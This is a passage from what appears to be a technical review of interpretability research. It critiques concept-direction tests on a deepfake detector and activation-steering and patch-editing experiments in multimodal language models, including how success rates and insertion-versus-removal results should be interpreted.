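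The paper gives no baseline for the 87% figure. About 78% of the test images are fake, so if the target images had the same mix and the detector usually classified them correctly, always answering "fake" would match the target about 78% of the time. Keeping the source's answer would match about 66% of the time. The transplant did better than both, but by less than 87% suggests. A separate result for pairs whose source and target answers differ would be more informative, because the transplant only has to change the answer in those pairs.

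In a second test, Vanian and colleagues added or removed selected concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, and corrected 99.8% of them. This shows that the directions can control the answer. It is weaker evidence that the detector normally relies on them, since the researchers chose changes that would push the answer towards the correct class. For example, one concept had a sensitivity score of 0.98 for "real", among the highest of all 16, but the detector could not have relied on it because the concept never occurred in any image.

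The concepts also seem to miss some of what distinguishes fake images from real ones. "Real-nose" occurred in 92% of real test images and 5% of fakes made with the DeepFakes method, but in 84% of those made with the NeuralTextures method. "Fake-mouth" occurred in 13% of real images and 15% of NeuralTextures fakes. The NeuralTextures fakes look almost real by these concepts, so the detector must either miss many of them or use features that the 16 concepts don't contain.

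### Steering a model towards a concept

Multimodal language models take an image and answer in text, so a test can check whether a changed activation makes the model mention something that isn't there. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested six such models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each concept, they collected 100 pairs of images with and without it, such as a scene with and without a cat. The concept vector *v* is the average difference between the model's activations for the two images in each pair, taken at the last position of the input. To steer the model on a new image, they add the vector to the activations *h* in one layer:

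h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, the change is as large as the average difference between the pairs. The success rate is how often the model then names the concept. The table gives the rate in each model's best layer, averaged over the six models.

| Type of concept | Examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Happiness, disgust | 75% |
| Object | Cat, apple | 59% |
| Visual style | Cartoon, Picasso | 26% |
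| Abstract concept | Justice, danger | 25% |

These rates are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen after the results were known. Success rose as the strength of the change, α, increased from 0.1 to 1, but at α = 5 it fell sharply in the last layers, probably because the model could no longer produce coherent text.

Subtracting the vector made the model mention an object less often even though the object was still in the image. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model needs the vector to name the object. But the model's internal score for the object's name rose sharply at the same time. They suggest that the model compensates by drawing more on the image, but acknowledge that they inferred this from its behaviour without observing the mechanism.

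A success shows that the vector is enough to produce the word, not that it represents a visual concept. The vector comes from the last position of the input, where the model prepares its answer, so in late layers it may just represent the word "cat". One of Deng and colleagues' own experiments suggests a similar limit. Adding a vector for auxiliary lines in geometry problems raised the scores of words such as "parallel" but not of words such as "connect", and it barely improved the model's solutions.

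Editing the patch vectors tests the visual side more directly. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaces one concept with another in every vector:

h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

where *a* and *b* are directions of length 1 for the old and new concepts. The new concept gets exactly the strength that the old one had, so nobody has to choose α.

Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, found that concept directions are much better at removing objects than at inserting them. The experiments changed only the patch vectors covering an object, such as a truck, in photographs given to the model LLaVA-1.5. Removing the truck direction often made the truck disappear from the caption, but adding another object's direction made the model name that object in at most 32% of 150 images. Copying in the patch vectors of a real object instead worked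 in 50%.

The difference comes from the variation between patches. A giraffe's neck, legs and spots produce different vectors, and a single direction can't reproduce that variation. Filling the area with copies of the object's average vector worked in 6.7% of images. Random vectors worked in 52.7% when they had the same average and pattern of variation as a real object's vectors, although none came from an actual image. The model also answered "yes" 88% of the time when asked whether the inserted object was present, and still answered "no" when asked about an unrelated absent object.

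Bhattacharjee notes that many kinds of disturbance can remove an object, while inserting one requires activations that the model recognizes as that object. A successful deletion is therefore weaker evidence than a successful insertion that a direction represents its concept.

Even when inserting a feature has the expected effect, it can do so for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15, and that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the network's normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about how common these dormant pathways are. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds artificial dormant pathways to real models and designs them to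 have no effect on the test inputs. Because their locations are known, researchers can check whether a method for detecting misleading interventions finds them.
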